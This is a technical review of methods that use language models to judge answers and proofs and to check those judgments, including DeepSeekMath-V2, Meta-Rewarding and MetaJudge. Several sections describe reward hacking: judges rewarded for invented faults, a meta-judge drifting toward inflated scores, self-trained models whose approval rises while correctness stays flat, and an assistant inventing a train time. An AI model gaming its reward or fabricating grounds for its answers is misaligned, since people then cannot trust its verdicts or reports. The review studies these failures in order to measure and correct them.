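There seems to be no published repeat of the seven-criterion test with current models, and judges now make far fewer errors before filtering. Li, Miao and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra judges 93.1% of the same 350 pairs correctly, which leaves 24 errors. A filter that matched the detection and false-alarm rates of Claude with the long rubric would remove about 13 of those errors and about 113 correct judgments, raising precision to 95%. A current meta-judge would probably do better, but it would still discard more correct judgments than errors if its false-alarm rate were above a few percent.

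Their own experiment is the closest later test, although it has no meta-judge. It uses JEV, which is far cheaper than GPT-6 and is a decision model of the kind described in the previous section. JEV was right on 78.6% of the 350 pairs. Keeping only verdicts with a stated probability of at least 0.9 left 138, of which 129 were correct, a precision of 93.5%. This threshold excluded 88% of JEV's errors, but also 53% of its correct verdicts.

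Li, Miao and colleagues send the uncertain pairs to GPT-6 for a new judgment instead of discarding them, so the evaluation still covers every pair. On 270 JudgeBench pairs that they hadn't used to set the threshold, the combined system was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 81.3% for JEV alone (with its probabilities averaged over both orders) and 93.0% for GPT-6 alone. The combined system sent 65% of the pairs to GPT-6.

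The right threshold varied widely between datasets. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, a threshold of 0.7 looked safe on 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. On new data, the combined system was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on RewardBench, an easier benchmark, but 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench.

Li, Miao and colleagues therefore recommend about 100 labels from each new task and a rule that allows for sampling error in the estimated loss. They tried this on the JudgeBench pairs made from Claude's answers, using 100 to set the threshold and 170 to test it. The rule set the threshold at 0.99, which sent 89% of the test pairs to GPT-6. The combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy of 94.7% but saved only 9% of the cost.

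## Meta-verifiers for mathematical proofs

Mathematical proofs are a good place to test a meta-judge because a fault that a judge reports in a proof usually either exists or doesn't. Papers on this subject call the judge a verifier and the meta-judge a meta-verifier. The JudgeBench experiments used the meta-judge's score to choose which judgments to keep. DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues released in November 2025, also uses the score as part of the judge's reward during training.

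### Right scores with invented faults

Shao and colleagues wanted a judge that could assess proofs without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scores 0. The judge writes an analysis that lists any faults and ends with a score. The team trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. At first the reward was

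format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where s′ is the judge's score and s is the mathematician's. The format term is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward doesn't depend on the faults the judge reports, so the judge can get the full reward for a wrong analysis. Suppose someone tries to prove that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n. They correctly factor the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1) and note that the product of three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 6. They then claim that n² + 1 is always a multiple of 5, which is false, since n = 1 gives 2. The theorem is true, but the proof depends on a false claim, so a mathematician gives it 0. If the judge also gives it 0 but wrongly blames the factorization, the judge still gets the full reward.

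To prevent this, mathematicians also graded a set of the judge's analyses. An analysis gets 0 if none of the faults it reports are real, and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all of them are real, the score fits them and the wording is accurate. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades from the problem, the proof and the analysis. They then multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's grade:

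format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's grade

The table applies both rewards to the example, assuming that the format is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Faults the judge reports | Judge's score | Meta-verifier's grade | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false claim about n² + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The false claim and the factorization | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
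| The factorization only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The grade in the last row follows the meta-verifier's instructions, which require it to treat any analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even when the proof has obvious errors. Only the comparison with the mathematician's score penalizes the judge for missing a fault.

### The rise from 0.85 to 0.96

With the new reward, the average grade of the judge's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores stayed as accurate as before. Since the only grades are 0, 0.5 and 1, these averages mean that the share of flawed analyses fell from 15–30% to 4–8%.

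However, these grades came from the same meta-verifier that had supplied the reward. Training a judge on a grader's marks will usually raise those marks, whether the judge stops inventing faults or learns to invent ones that the grader accepts. In a better test, mathematicians would grade analyses from before and after the change without knowing which were which. Shao and colleagues don't report such a test, or how often the meta-verifier agreed with the mathematicians.

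A judge can also raise its average grade by reporting fewer faults, and the new reward encourages this in borderline cases. Suppose a proof deserves either 0.5 or 1, and let q be the chance that it deserves 0.5. Under the old reward, the judge earns 0.5 + q/2 on average if it objects and gives 0.5, and 1 − q/2 if it approves the proof. Objecting therefore earns a higher reward on average whenever q is above 1/2.

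Under the new reward, approving still earns 1 − q/2, but objecting earns only q × r, because an invented fault earns nothing. Objecting earns more than approving only if q(r + 1/2) is greater than 1. Even a judge that always names the right fault earns more by objecting only if q is above 2/3, and if r is 1/2 or less, objecting never earns more.

This may suit a judge whose objections people will read, since a vague suspicion isn't much use to them. But it could also make the judge more lenient. The unchanged accuracy doesn't rule this out, because fewer false accusations could offset more missed faults, and Shao and colleagues don't report the two separately.

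They also used the meta-verifier to train the model that writes the proofs. After each proof, this model assesses its own work. The proof's score makes up 76% of the model's reward, and the quality of the assessment makes up 24%. A fatally flawed proof can therefore earn 0.24 if the model correctly explains what is wrong, but earns nothing if the model presents it as perfect. Mathematicians confirmed that the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but that result doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

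### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the proof-writing model improves, its errors become subtler, and labelling new training examples for the judge takes mathematicians longer. Shao and colleagues automated the work in three steps:

1. The judge writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm its findings.
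3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1. In any other case, the team discards the proof or sends it to a mathematician.

As a hypothetical example, let n be 16, m be 5 and k be 2. Suppose the judge invents a fault in 20% of its analyses of a correct proof. If one invented fault were enough to mark a proof as flawed, 97% of correct proofs would get the wrong label. If each meta-check wrongly confirms an invented fault 20% of the time, a majority of five checks confirms only about 6% of invented faults.

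For comparison, the table also covers a proof with a fault so subtle that only 10% of analyses notice it, though the meta-verifier always confirms it. The outcomes assume that all errors are independent, that invented faults always lead to the same score, and that the judge invents no faults in the flawed proof.

| Outcome | Correct proof | Subtly flawed proof |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled flawed | 1.4% | 48.5% |
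| Labelled correct | 83.0% | 18.5% |
| Discarded or sent to a mathematician | 15.6% | 32.9% |

The meta-verifier protects correct proofs, but it can't lower the 18.5% rate at which flawed proofs get a perfect label. In those cases none of the 16 analyses mentioned the fault, so the meta-verifier had nothing to check. With 64 analyses, the chance that all of them miss the fault would fall to about 0.1%. More analyses would also produce more invented faults, so the meta-checks become more important as the number of analyses grows.

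Repetition doesn't help when a proof has a fault that the judge can't detect at all. The proof gets a label of 1 and goes into the training data, so the judge learns to accept that kind of fault. This scheme replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that its labels agreed well with mathematicians' judgments, but give no figure.

### When every judgment misses the fault

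*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* reports an audit of NVIDIA's Nemotron system that found a fault of this kind. The system searches for olympiad proofs, and two models each judge every candidate eight times. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give full marks. The team tested this rule on 300 proofs, using scores from a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as the reference.

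The rule accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. One of the remaining two had a minor gap. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refutes its answer, yet it got full marks in all 16 judgments and in eight more from a third model. The jury probably misses some kinds of error too. At the 2026 IMO, the system's judges and the jury both overestimated the system's total by about two points, on the same two problems.

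Requiring unanimity also rejected 81% of the proofs that the jury considered correct (about 100 of 123). In a search, this mostly slows the process, because the system can keep revising a rejected proof. A labelling scheme that required unanimity would label most correct proofs as flawed.

Counting votes couldn't solve this problem. When the team allowed up to two objections out of 16, they accepted about 27 more correct proofs and about 28 more incorrect ones. So when a proof drew only one or two objections, those objections were right about half the time. A meta-verifier that could tell good objections from bad ones would be most useful for these proofs, but Nemotron's search doesn't include one.

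### Confirming a fault and finding one

Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one and takes fewer examples to learn, but they don't report an experiment that compares the two tasks. The claim is plausible for faults like the one in the divisibility proof. The judge has to check every step to find that fault, while the meta-verifier can confirm it just by trying n = 1.

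Rejecting a false objection can be much harder. If the judge objects that a step doesn't follow, the meta-verifier may have to prove the step to show that the objection is wrong. For a difficult step, that could take as much skill as writing the original proof.

When strong models wrongly fault a proof, they also tend to exaggerate a minor issue rather than invent one. One test in *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) has models judge 888 proofs annotated by experts. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A meta-verifier that checks only whether the omission exists will confirm the false accusation. To reject it, the meta-verifier has to judge how much the omission matters, and a similar model may be too strict in the same way.

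The same results limit how much any check of reported faults could achieve. Besides the 95 valid proofs it rejected, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed ones. Even a perfect check of its reported faults could therefore correct at most 95 of its 207 wrong verdicts. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model, rejected 17 valid proofs and accepted 251 flawed ones, so the check could correct at most 17 of 268. (The paper calls these accepted flawed proofs "false positives", a term it also uses for false alarms.)

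Besides repeating the same analysis, a verifier can find more faults by checking a proof in parts. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks the modules one at a time, so it never has to keep track of the whole proof. A second model call, the "calibrator", then reviews the reported errors and sets aside minor objections, depending on how strict the user wants it to be.

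On 200 competition proofs, the modular method and an ordinary judge that read the whole proof each found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. It also found more of the errors than the ordinary judge in 100 research papers whose authors later corrected them. Barkallah and colleagues combine several runs by rejecting a proof if any run finds an error. As in DeepSeekMath-V2, extra runs find more real errors but also add false ones.

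### Giving the meta-verifier the answers

In *AdvancedMathBench*, the meta-verifier receives expert annotations that record the step with the first fatal error, any minor errors before it, and what is wrong with each. The judge gets credit for finding an error only if it identifies the right step for essentially the right reason. The prompt forbids the meta-verifier to grade the proof from scratch.

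A complete match earns a score of 1. A judge that finds the fatal error but misses minor ones, or adds a few false ones, earns 0.75. A judge that rejects a flawed proof for mostly wrong reasons earns 0.5, and one that gives the wrong verdict earns 0. This meta-verifier also penalizes missed faults, unlike DeepSeekMath-V2's, which would give a 1 to an analysis that approves a flawed proof.

The meta-verifier is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and it agreed with experts' assessments 96.7% of the time. When it had to judge proofs without the annotations, it rejected only 38.7% of the flawed ones. The high agreement therefore depends mostly on the annotations and is little evidence that a model could check an analysis without them. If the judge finds a real fault that the experts overlooked, the annotations will also mislead the meta-verifier into counting it as a false positive.

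Grading the reasons changes how the judges compare. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its score on them fell to 55.1% once the meta-verifier graded its reasons, an average of 0.75 per correct rejection. A correct rejection scores at least 0.5 whatever the reasons, so up to half of them could have missed the main error. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of the flawed proofs, but its correct rejections averaged 0.92. It missed far more errors but described the ones it found more accurately, perhaps because it objected only to the clearest ones.

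The team also tested whether rewarding good reasoning produces better verdicts. They trained one version of Intern-S2-Preview-35B with a reward for the verdict alone and another with the meta-verifier's grade as the reward, then tested both on 94 held-out proofs.

| Training | Flawed proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 76.1% |
| Reward for the verdict | 67.3% | 65.5% |
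| Reward from the meta-verifier | 72.1% | 66.1% |

The meta-verifier's reward did slightly better on both measures, but the evidence is weak. With at most 94 flawed proofs, a difference of 4.8 percentage points amounts to fewer than five proofs. The reward also gave the judge more human information about where each error was and why it mattered, so the gain may come from better labels, and a meta-verifier without them might not produce it. Later changes to the training data, and a rule that all eight passes must accept a proof, raised the harmonic mean of the two rates by 13.1 points, from 69.0 to 82.1, compared with 2.6 points from the meta-verifier's reward.

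### Critiques, training examples and filtered issues

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested a second check that looks for both missed errors and correct steps marked as incorrect. Qwen3-32B marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, then critiques its own marking and merges the critique into a final version. The team used these final markings to train a smaller judge, and compared them with markings chosen by a vote among 16 independent attempts.

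The trained judges were tested on 3,400 solutions that experts had marked. One kind of judge gives only verdicts, and the other also writes reasons. Each score below is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of the training markings | Verdicts only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One attempt, plus critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
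| Vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the final verdict, plus critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

The critique improved on a single attempt by about two points, a more encouraging result than in Biskupski and Kleber's experiment, where most models made their judgments worse when told to correct them. Voting on each step helped more, but it takes 16 model calls per solution, while the critique takes three. Adding the critique after a vote on the final verdict made little difference to one judge and made the other worse. This suggests that the critique mostly corrects random errors, which a vote also removes, and does less to correct errors the model makes consistently.

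The Nemotron team used meta-verification only to make training data. Their corpus of 414,890 examples includes 52,016 in which a model checks an assessment of a proof, using essentially the same prompt as DeepSeekMath-V2. The other examples cover writing, revising and judging proofs. The team hoped to teach one model all of these skills. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* does not compare training with and without the meta-verification examples, so their effect is unknown.

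*CAPE* reports the largest improvement, a fall in invented issues from 19% to 4%, but this result is the hardest to assess. The paper mentions it briefly and again in its discussion of limitations, but neither passage gives a sample size or explains who decided which issues were invented. If issues were counted as invented because the meta-verifier gave them low scores, the drop would be almost automatic, because the system deletes low-scoring issues. The paper's ablations, which compare versions of the system with different parts changed, test components other than the meta-verifier.

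The figures also don't show how many real issues the filter deleted. Suppose the judge reports 100 issues, 19 of them invented. The filter could lower the invented share to about 4% by deleting 16 invented issues and keeping all 81 real ones. It could also reach 4% by deleting 17 invented issues and 33 of the real ones.

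## Comparing judgments in pairs in Meta-Rewarding

DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier grades one analysis at a time, while Meta-Rewarding, an older method, compares judgments in pairs. The preprint *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024) introduced the term "LLM-as-a-Meta-Judge", and Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) later published a shorter version of the paper.

A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers prompts, judges its own answers and, as a meta-judge, compares its own judgments. In an earlier method, Self-Rewarding, a model also learned from the answers it scored highly, but it got no further training as a judge after some initial fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues expected such a model to stop improving once its answers became too good for it to judge well, and added the meta-judge to prevent this.

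### From 11 judgments to one training pair

Before the first round, the team fine-tuned the model on answers that people had ranked, so the method uses some human labels. In each of the four rounds, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every answer 11 times on a five-point rubric. It learns to prefer answers with higher average scores, favouring shorter ones when scores are close.

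To train the judge, the team takes the answer whose 11 scores vary most and compares the judgments of it:

1. The meta-judge receives the prompt, the answer, the rubric and two of the judgments. It explains which is more accurate and names a winner.
2. It compares the same two judgments again in the opposite order. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, so this takes up to 110 comparisons per prompt.
3. The team weights each win by position. If w₁ and w₂ are the total wins in first and second position, a win in first position counts as w₂/(w₁ + w₂) and a win in second position as w₁/(w₁ + w₂). If 68% of wins go to the first position, a win there counts as 0.32 and a win in second position as 0.68.
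4. Each judgment m gets an Elo score εₘ, named after the chess rating. The model behind it gives m a chance of 1/(1 + e^−(εₘ − εₙ)) of beating n, and the team chooses the scores that best fit the weighted wins.
5. The judgment with the highest Elo score becomes the preferred example and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected example. Training makes the model more likely to write the first relative to the second.

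Showing the meta-judge both orders removes more position bias than the weights do. If it picks the same judgment both times, that judgment gets 0.32 + 0.68 = 1 and the other gets 0. If it picks whichever judgment comes first both times, each gets 0.32, a draw. The weights mainly affect how strongly such a draw pulls the two Elo scores together.

Only the first two rounds train the judge. The last two train the model on answers alone.

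### Better answers

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length. The Self-Rewarding column gives results for the same procedure without the meta-judge.

| Round | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Start, after fine-tuning | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
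| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The original Llama model won 22.9% of the time, so Meta-Rewarding gained 16.5 points. Self-Rewarding, which has no meta-judge, gained 12.6. The meta-judge's advantage varied between rounds, at 2.3 points in round 2, 0.6 in round 3 and 4.0 in round 4. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and Self-Rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points. The meta-judge probably helped, but most of the improvement came from the rest of the procedure.

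The team also used a larger outside model, Starling-RM-34B, to choose between answers, but the win rate after the first round was only 24.6%. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) got clearly better results with another outside judge, AutoJ-13B, than with self-judging. The smaller AutoJ-6B roughly matched self-judging. An outside judge can therefore be better or worse than the model itself.

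### Weaker evidence of better judging

Better answers don't establish that the model became a better judge, so Wu and colleagues tested this separately. In one test, GPT-4 chose between two answers from the original Llama model, and the team kept the pairs on which its choice survived a change of order. They put the number of pairs at 170, but the published percentages fit 168 exactly, which gives these counts:

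| Judge | Agreed with GPT-4 | Disagreed | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 87 | 67 | 14 |
| After fine-tuning | 72 | 67 | 29 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 73 | 56 | 39 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 78 | 53 | 37 |
| Self-Rewarding, round 4 | 85 | 75 | 8 |

Excluding ties, the final Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 on 60% of pairs and the Self-Rewarding judge on 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Meta-Rewarding judge was wrong less often than the original model, but it was also right less often, because it tied on more than a fifth of the pairs. A tie meant that two averages of 11 scores were equal, so the judge was often giving both answers the same marks repeatedly.

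In a second test, each judge picked its highest- and lowest-scoring answers out of seven, and GPT-4 checked the choice. The paper reports its largest gain after round 2, when the Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 72.3% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 60.0% for Self-Rewarding. The fine-tuned model had scored 73.5% before either method began, so two rounds of Meta-Rewarding's judge training had roughly preserved its ability, while Self-Rewarding had reduced it. By round 4 the two methods were almost level, at 79.3% for Meta-Rewarding and 78.4% for Self-Rewarding.

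Agreement with human rankings was 63.2% after fine-tuning, 57.7% after round 1, 66.6% after round 2 and 63.0% after round 4. The preprint acknowledges that the improvement didn't last, and suggests that the model's answers had become less like the human-written ones in the test. It also lists as a weakness the limited improvement in judging answers the model hadn't written. The published version omits both remarks.

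All three tests measure whether the judge ranks answers correctly, not whether its reasons are grounded, although the meta-judge reads those reasons in every comparison.

### A preference for high scores and first place

When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time in round 1 and 97.7% of the time in round 2, after one round of training. Always picking the higher score, without reading any reasons, would have produced almost the same choices in round 2. If a judge overrates an answer about as often as it underrates it, a good meta-judge should prefer the lower score in about half of these comparisons.

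This bias reinforces itself because the judge learns from the winning judgments to give higher scores, and the same model then acts as the meta-judge in the next round. The average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 over the two rounds. It also started giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, which the rubric doesn't allow. Wu and colleagues say the five-point scale is a weakness because it produces many ties and leaves little room to register further improvement.

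Position bias also grew. When two judgments gave the same score, the meta-judge preferred the one shown first in 47.8% of comparisons in round 1 and 87.8% in round 2. Pairwise comparison should be most useful in these cases, since only the reasons can separate the two judgments. A meta-judge that makes the same choice in both orders produces one win in each position. Since only 12.2% of wins in round 2 were in second position, the meta-judge's choice was stable on at most about a quarter of these pairs and depended on the order for the rest.

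The team says this bias persisted despite the swapping and weighting and prevented further gains from training the judge in round 3. The meta-judge also preferred longer judgments, so the team dropped pairs in which the winning judgment exceeded 1,100 characters in round 1 and 1,000 in round 2.

Some much newer models still have a strong position bias when they compare texts. *BayesJudge* (2026) showed three judges pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on the order for 908 pairs, favouring the second position in 794 and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, favouring the second position in 68 and the first in 38. The direction of the bias differs from Meta-Rewarding's, so each model needs its own measured correction.

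### When both judgments are ungrounded

A pairwise meta-judge has to name a winner even if both judgments are bad. Suppose the judge produces these two judgments of the assistant that invented the 22:18 train from Leeds:

- Judgment A gives 5 out of 5 because "the departure time matches the tool results".
- Judgment B gives 4 out of 5 because "the time matches the second search, but the answer omits the platform".

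No search returned 22:18, so both judgments are ungrounded. B is slightly less wrong because its score is closer to the low score the answer deserves. A meta-judge with the high-score bias would pick A in both orders, and training would then make the model more likely to claim a match that doesn't exist. Picking B would favor the more accurate score, but it would still reward an invented match. A meta-judge that rated each judgment separately could give both a 1, and a threshold filter would discard them.

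No cut-off on the Elo scores would separate sound judgments from bad ones, because only the differences between scores mean anything. If A scores 0.55 and B scores −0.55, the model gives A a 75% chance of winning. Adding 10 to both scores leaves that chance unchanged, and two excellent judgments could have the same scores as these two. Meta-Rewarding also calculates the scores separately for each answer, so the best judgment of the Leeds answer could be worse than the worst judgment of another answer.

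One fix could be to let the meta-judge reject both judgments. Another could be to add a judgment known to be sound, such as one that gives a 1 because 22:18 appears in none of the results, and discard any judgment that clearly loses to it. The second fix would need a meta-judge that isn't biased toward high scores, because otherwise the sound judgment would usually lose to A's 5.

*Judging with Many Minds* (2025) tests two ways of using a pool of judgments. In one, the meta-judge selects the best judgment, which creates the same problem. In the other, it reads the pool and writes its own verdict, so it could in principle conclude that 22:18 was invented even if every judgment missed it.

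### Training judges on pairs with a known winner

Some later work reuses the scheme almost unchanged. *Meta-Learning Reinforcement Learning for Crypto-Return Prediction* (2025) has one model forecast cryptocurrency returns, judge the forecasts and compare the judgments using Elo scores. But according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the most common way to train judges now is to reward a judge when its verdict matches a known preference. *J1* (2025) includes a stricter reward, given only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders of the two answers, so a judge that always chooses the first position would get no reward.

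A model can also make such pairs itself. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge answers about images. The model wrote one description of an image, then inserted errors into another, so the team knew which should win. For questions with short answers, the team treated the model's most frequent answer as the better one. They trained the judge only on judgments that picked the expected winner whichever answer came first. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of such judges, rose from 38.3% to 53.8% over four rounds, though it dropped in the third. On a second benchmark it rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%.

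*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) updates a judge while one model invents tasks and another solves them. The judge returns a score without reasons. It learns to prefer the solver's answer to the task-writer's, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks to one written in a single attempt. At first, the assembled answer was often not the better one. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred it only 21.1% of the time in the first round, though this later rose to between 70% and 80%.

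Even so, the solver kept improving for ten rounds. With a fixed judge, it levelled off after about three rounds and finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. This is better evidence for training the judge than Meta-Rewarding provides. But there was no meta-judge, and the result supports training on labels that come from how each answer was produced, not from a model's opinion of the answers.

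Two other experiments show that training can fail badly when a model's own approval is the reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems, with written reasoning suppressed to keep accuracy low. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of judges from three model families accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average, even though approval had to be unanimous. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. Including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 1% of problems prevented the collapse.

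Zhou also found that the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, instead of 71.9%, when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review. Scoring the original answer first, as suggested earlier for TravelBench's meta-judge, might likewise make a judge comparing two judgments less likely to be swayed by one that confidently gives a 5, although a score on a five-point rubric is harder to check than the answer to a sum.

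Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts or for consistency leaves its reasons unchecked. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a judge to give verdicts and critiques that agree across repeated attempts, but judgments A and B already agree that 22:18 matches the search results. *Judging the Justification* (2026) scores each rationale on whether its claims are sound, whether it covers what matters and whether it supports the verdict, then combines this score with whether the verdict is correct. If every sampled verdict is correct, it still forms training pairs from the better and worse rationales. Because each judgment is scored before pairing, this approach could also reject a whole set of ungrounded judgments. However, the training data has no reference rationales, so the method depends on the auditor's ability to detect invented reasons.

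## Checking a judge's reasons against a human checklist

If people have already explained which of two answers they prefer and why, a meta-judge can compare their reasons with the judge's instead of assessing the judge's reasons unaided. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a system, MetaJudge, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*.

### From comments to a score

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators compare two answers and comment on both. GPT-5 splits the comments on each pair into separate points, drops vague remarks and merges duplicates. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs with three to seven points each (4.4 on average).

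The judge compares the same two answers, lists its reasons in order of importance and gives a verdict. In the tests, it must list a fixed number of reasons, such as five. A second model then matches the judge's reasons to the points on the human checklist. A reason scores 1 if it fully covers a point, and 0 if it misses the point, contradicts it or is too vague to locate the problem. Partial matches score 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Each reason can be matched to only one point on the checklist, so "B follows the instructions better" can't get credit for identifying four different faults.

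If pair k has Hₖ human points, and Sₖ is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching gives, the judge's score over N pairs is

rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ Sₖ/Hₖ

This is the average share of human points that the judge recovers.

In the paper's main example, a user asks for advertisements for something called Tips, about playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The annotators preferred answer B. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B, but for different reasons.

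| Human point | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never mentions the name "Tips" | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |

So o3 scores 75% and o3-mini scores 0%. The o3-mini judge gave B credit for a heading that describes the ads as under 100 characters, but didn't count the characters. It also praised B for labelling each option.

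The human points can be disputed. Three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters, but only if hashtags count, and the user never said whether the limit applied to characters or words. A judge that reasonably took the limit to mean words would lose this point.

### Similar verdicts, different reasons

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best model covered only about 40% of the points on the human checklist. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts were likewise nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro's, but it scored much lower on reasons. Newer models may do better.

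The 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how many points a single person would recover. The checklists combine comments from several annotators, who notice different things. One pair concerns a claim that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised her ministers. Three annotators' comments produced a three-point checklist, but one annotator made only one of those points. That annotator would score 33% as a judge, whereas GPT-5 scored 100%.

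A more forgiving test gives much higher figures. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked only whether a judge's rationale captured the main reasons in a reference rationale. The table gives their results on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts whose reasons didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9% | 12.5% |
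| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

By this measure, GPT-5 gave matching reasons for 88% of its correct verdicts. A judge can recognise the main reason B is better and still leave out several smaller faults, so a rationale consistency of 40% doesn't mean 60% of a judge's reasons are wrong. Wang and colleagues' average also includes pairs where the judge chose the wrong answer.

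Gemini 3 Pro's 5.6% probably makes it look better than it is, because the model both combined the annotators' comments into the reference rationales and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid justifications, but argue that this matters little in practice because other strong models also match the references. Those models may match because they reason like Gemini, though, which wouldn't make the references right.

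Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually describes a model that pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own. Lai and colleagues' term, "spurious correctness", fits o3-mini better, because the model relied on superficial features and nothing suggests that it was pretending.

### Why matching is easier than grading

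Wang and colleagues repeated the matching with a second model to see whether the scores depended on the matcher. The scores from Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.983 and a typical difference of 0.006.

Matching is fairly easy because the annotators have already done the difficult part. The matcher only has to identify "A omits the product name" and "A never mentions Tips" as the same point. A model grading the ads from scratch would have to identify the name as important, check both ads for it, and weigh its absence from A against B's failure to mention playing in advance.

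However, the R² compares each judge's average score, so mistakes on individual pairs can cancel out. It also compares two models with each other, not with people. Lai and colleagues measured agreement pair by pair when choosing a cheaper replacement for Gemini 3 Pro. On HelpSteer3, four open models agreed with its yes-or-no decisions, with F1 scores between 76% and 84%. Their task is harder, since the model must also decide which reasons were decisive, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about discarding a judgment based on a single match.

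### Valid reasons that earn nothing

The score can also give no credit for true reasons. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a user wants a list of moves for a video game character. The errors listed for answer B in the human checklist are a wrong name for the setting, inconsistently formatted lists and a missing section. A judge trained only on verdicts pointed out two typos in B, "novelists" for "movelist" and "Valcia" for "Valencia", and scored 0 out of 3. Wang and colleagues present this as an example of degraded reasoning, even though both typos are in B.

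The problem is worse because GPT-5 is instructed to keep only faults when it builds the checklists. A judge that correctly names a strength of the better answer may therefore get no credit.

An invented reason has little effect on the score. A judge that recovers 40% of 4.4 points has the equivalent of fewer than two full matches among its five reasons. The other reasons could be valid, trivial or false without changing the score. The table applies three checks to reasons that a judge might give for preferring answer B in the advertisement example.

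| Reason | Supports the verdict | True of the answers | On the human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A never mentions "Tips" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A never tells readers to get the product | Yes | Yes | No |
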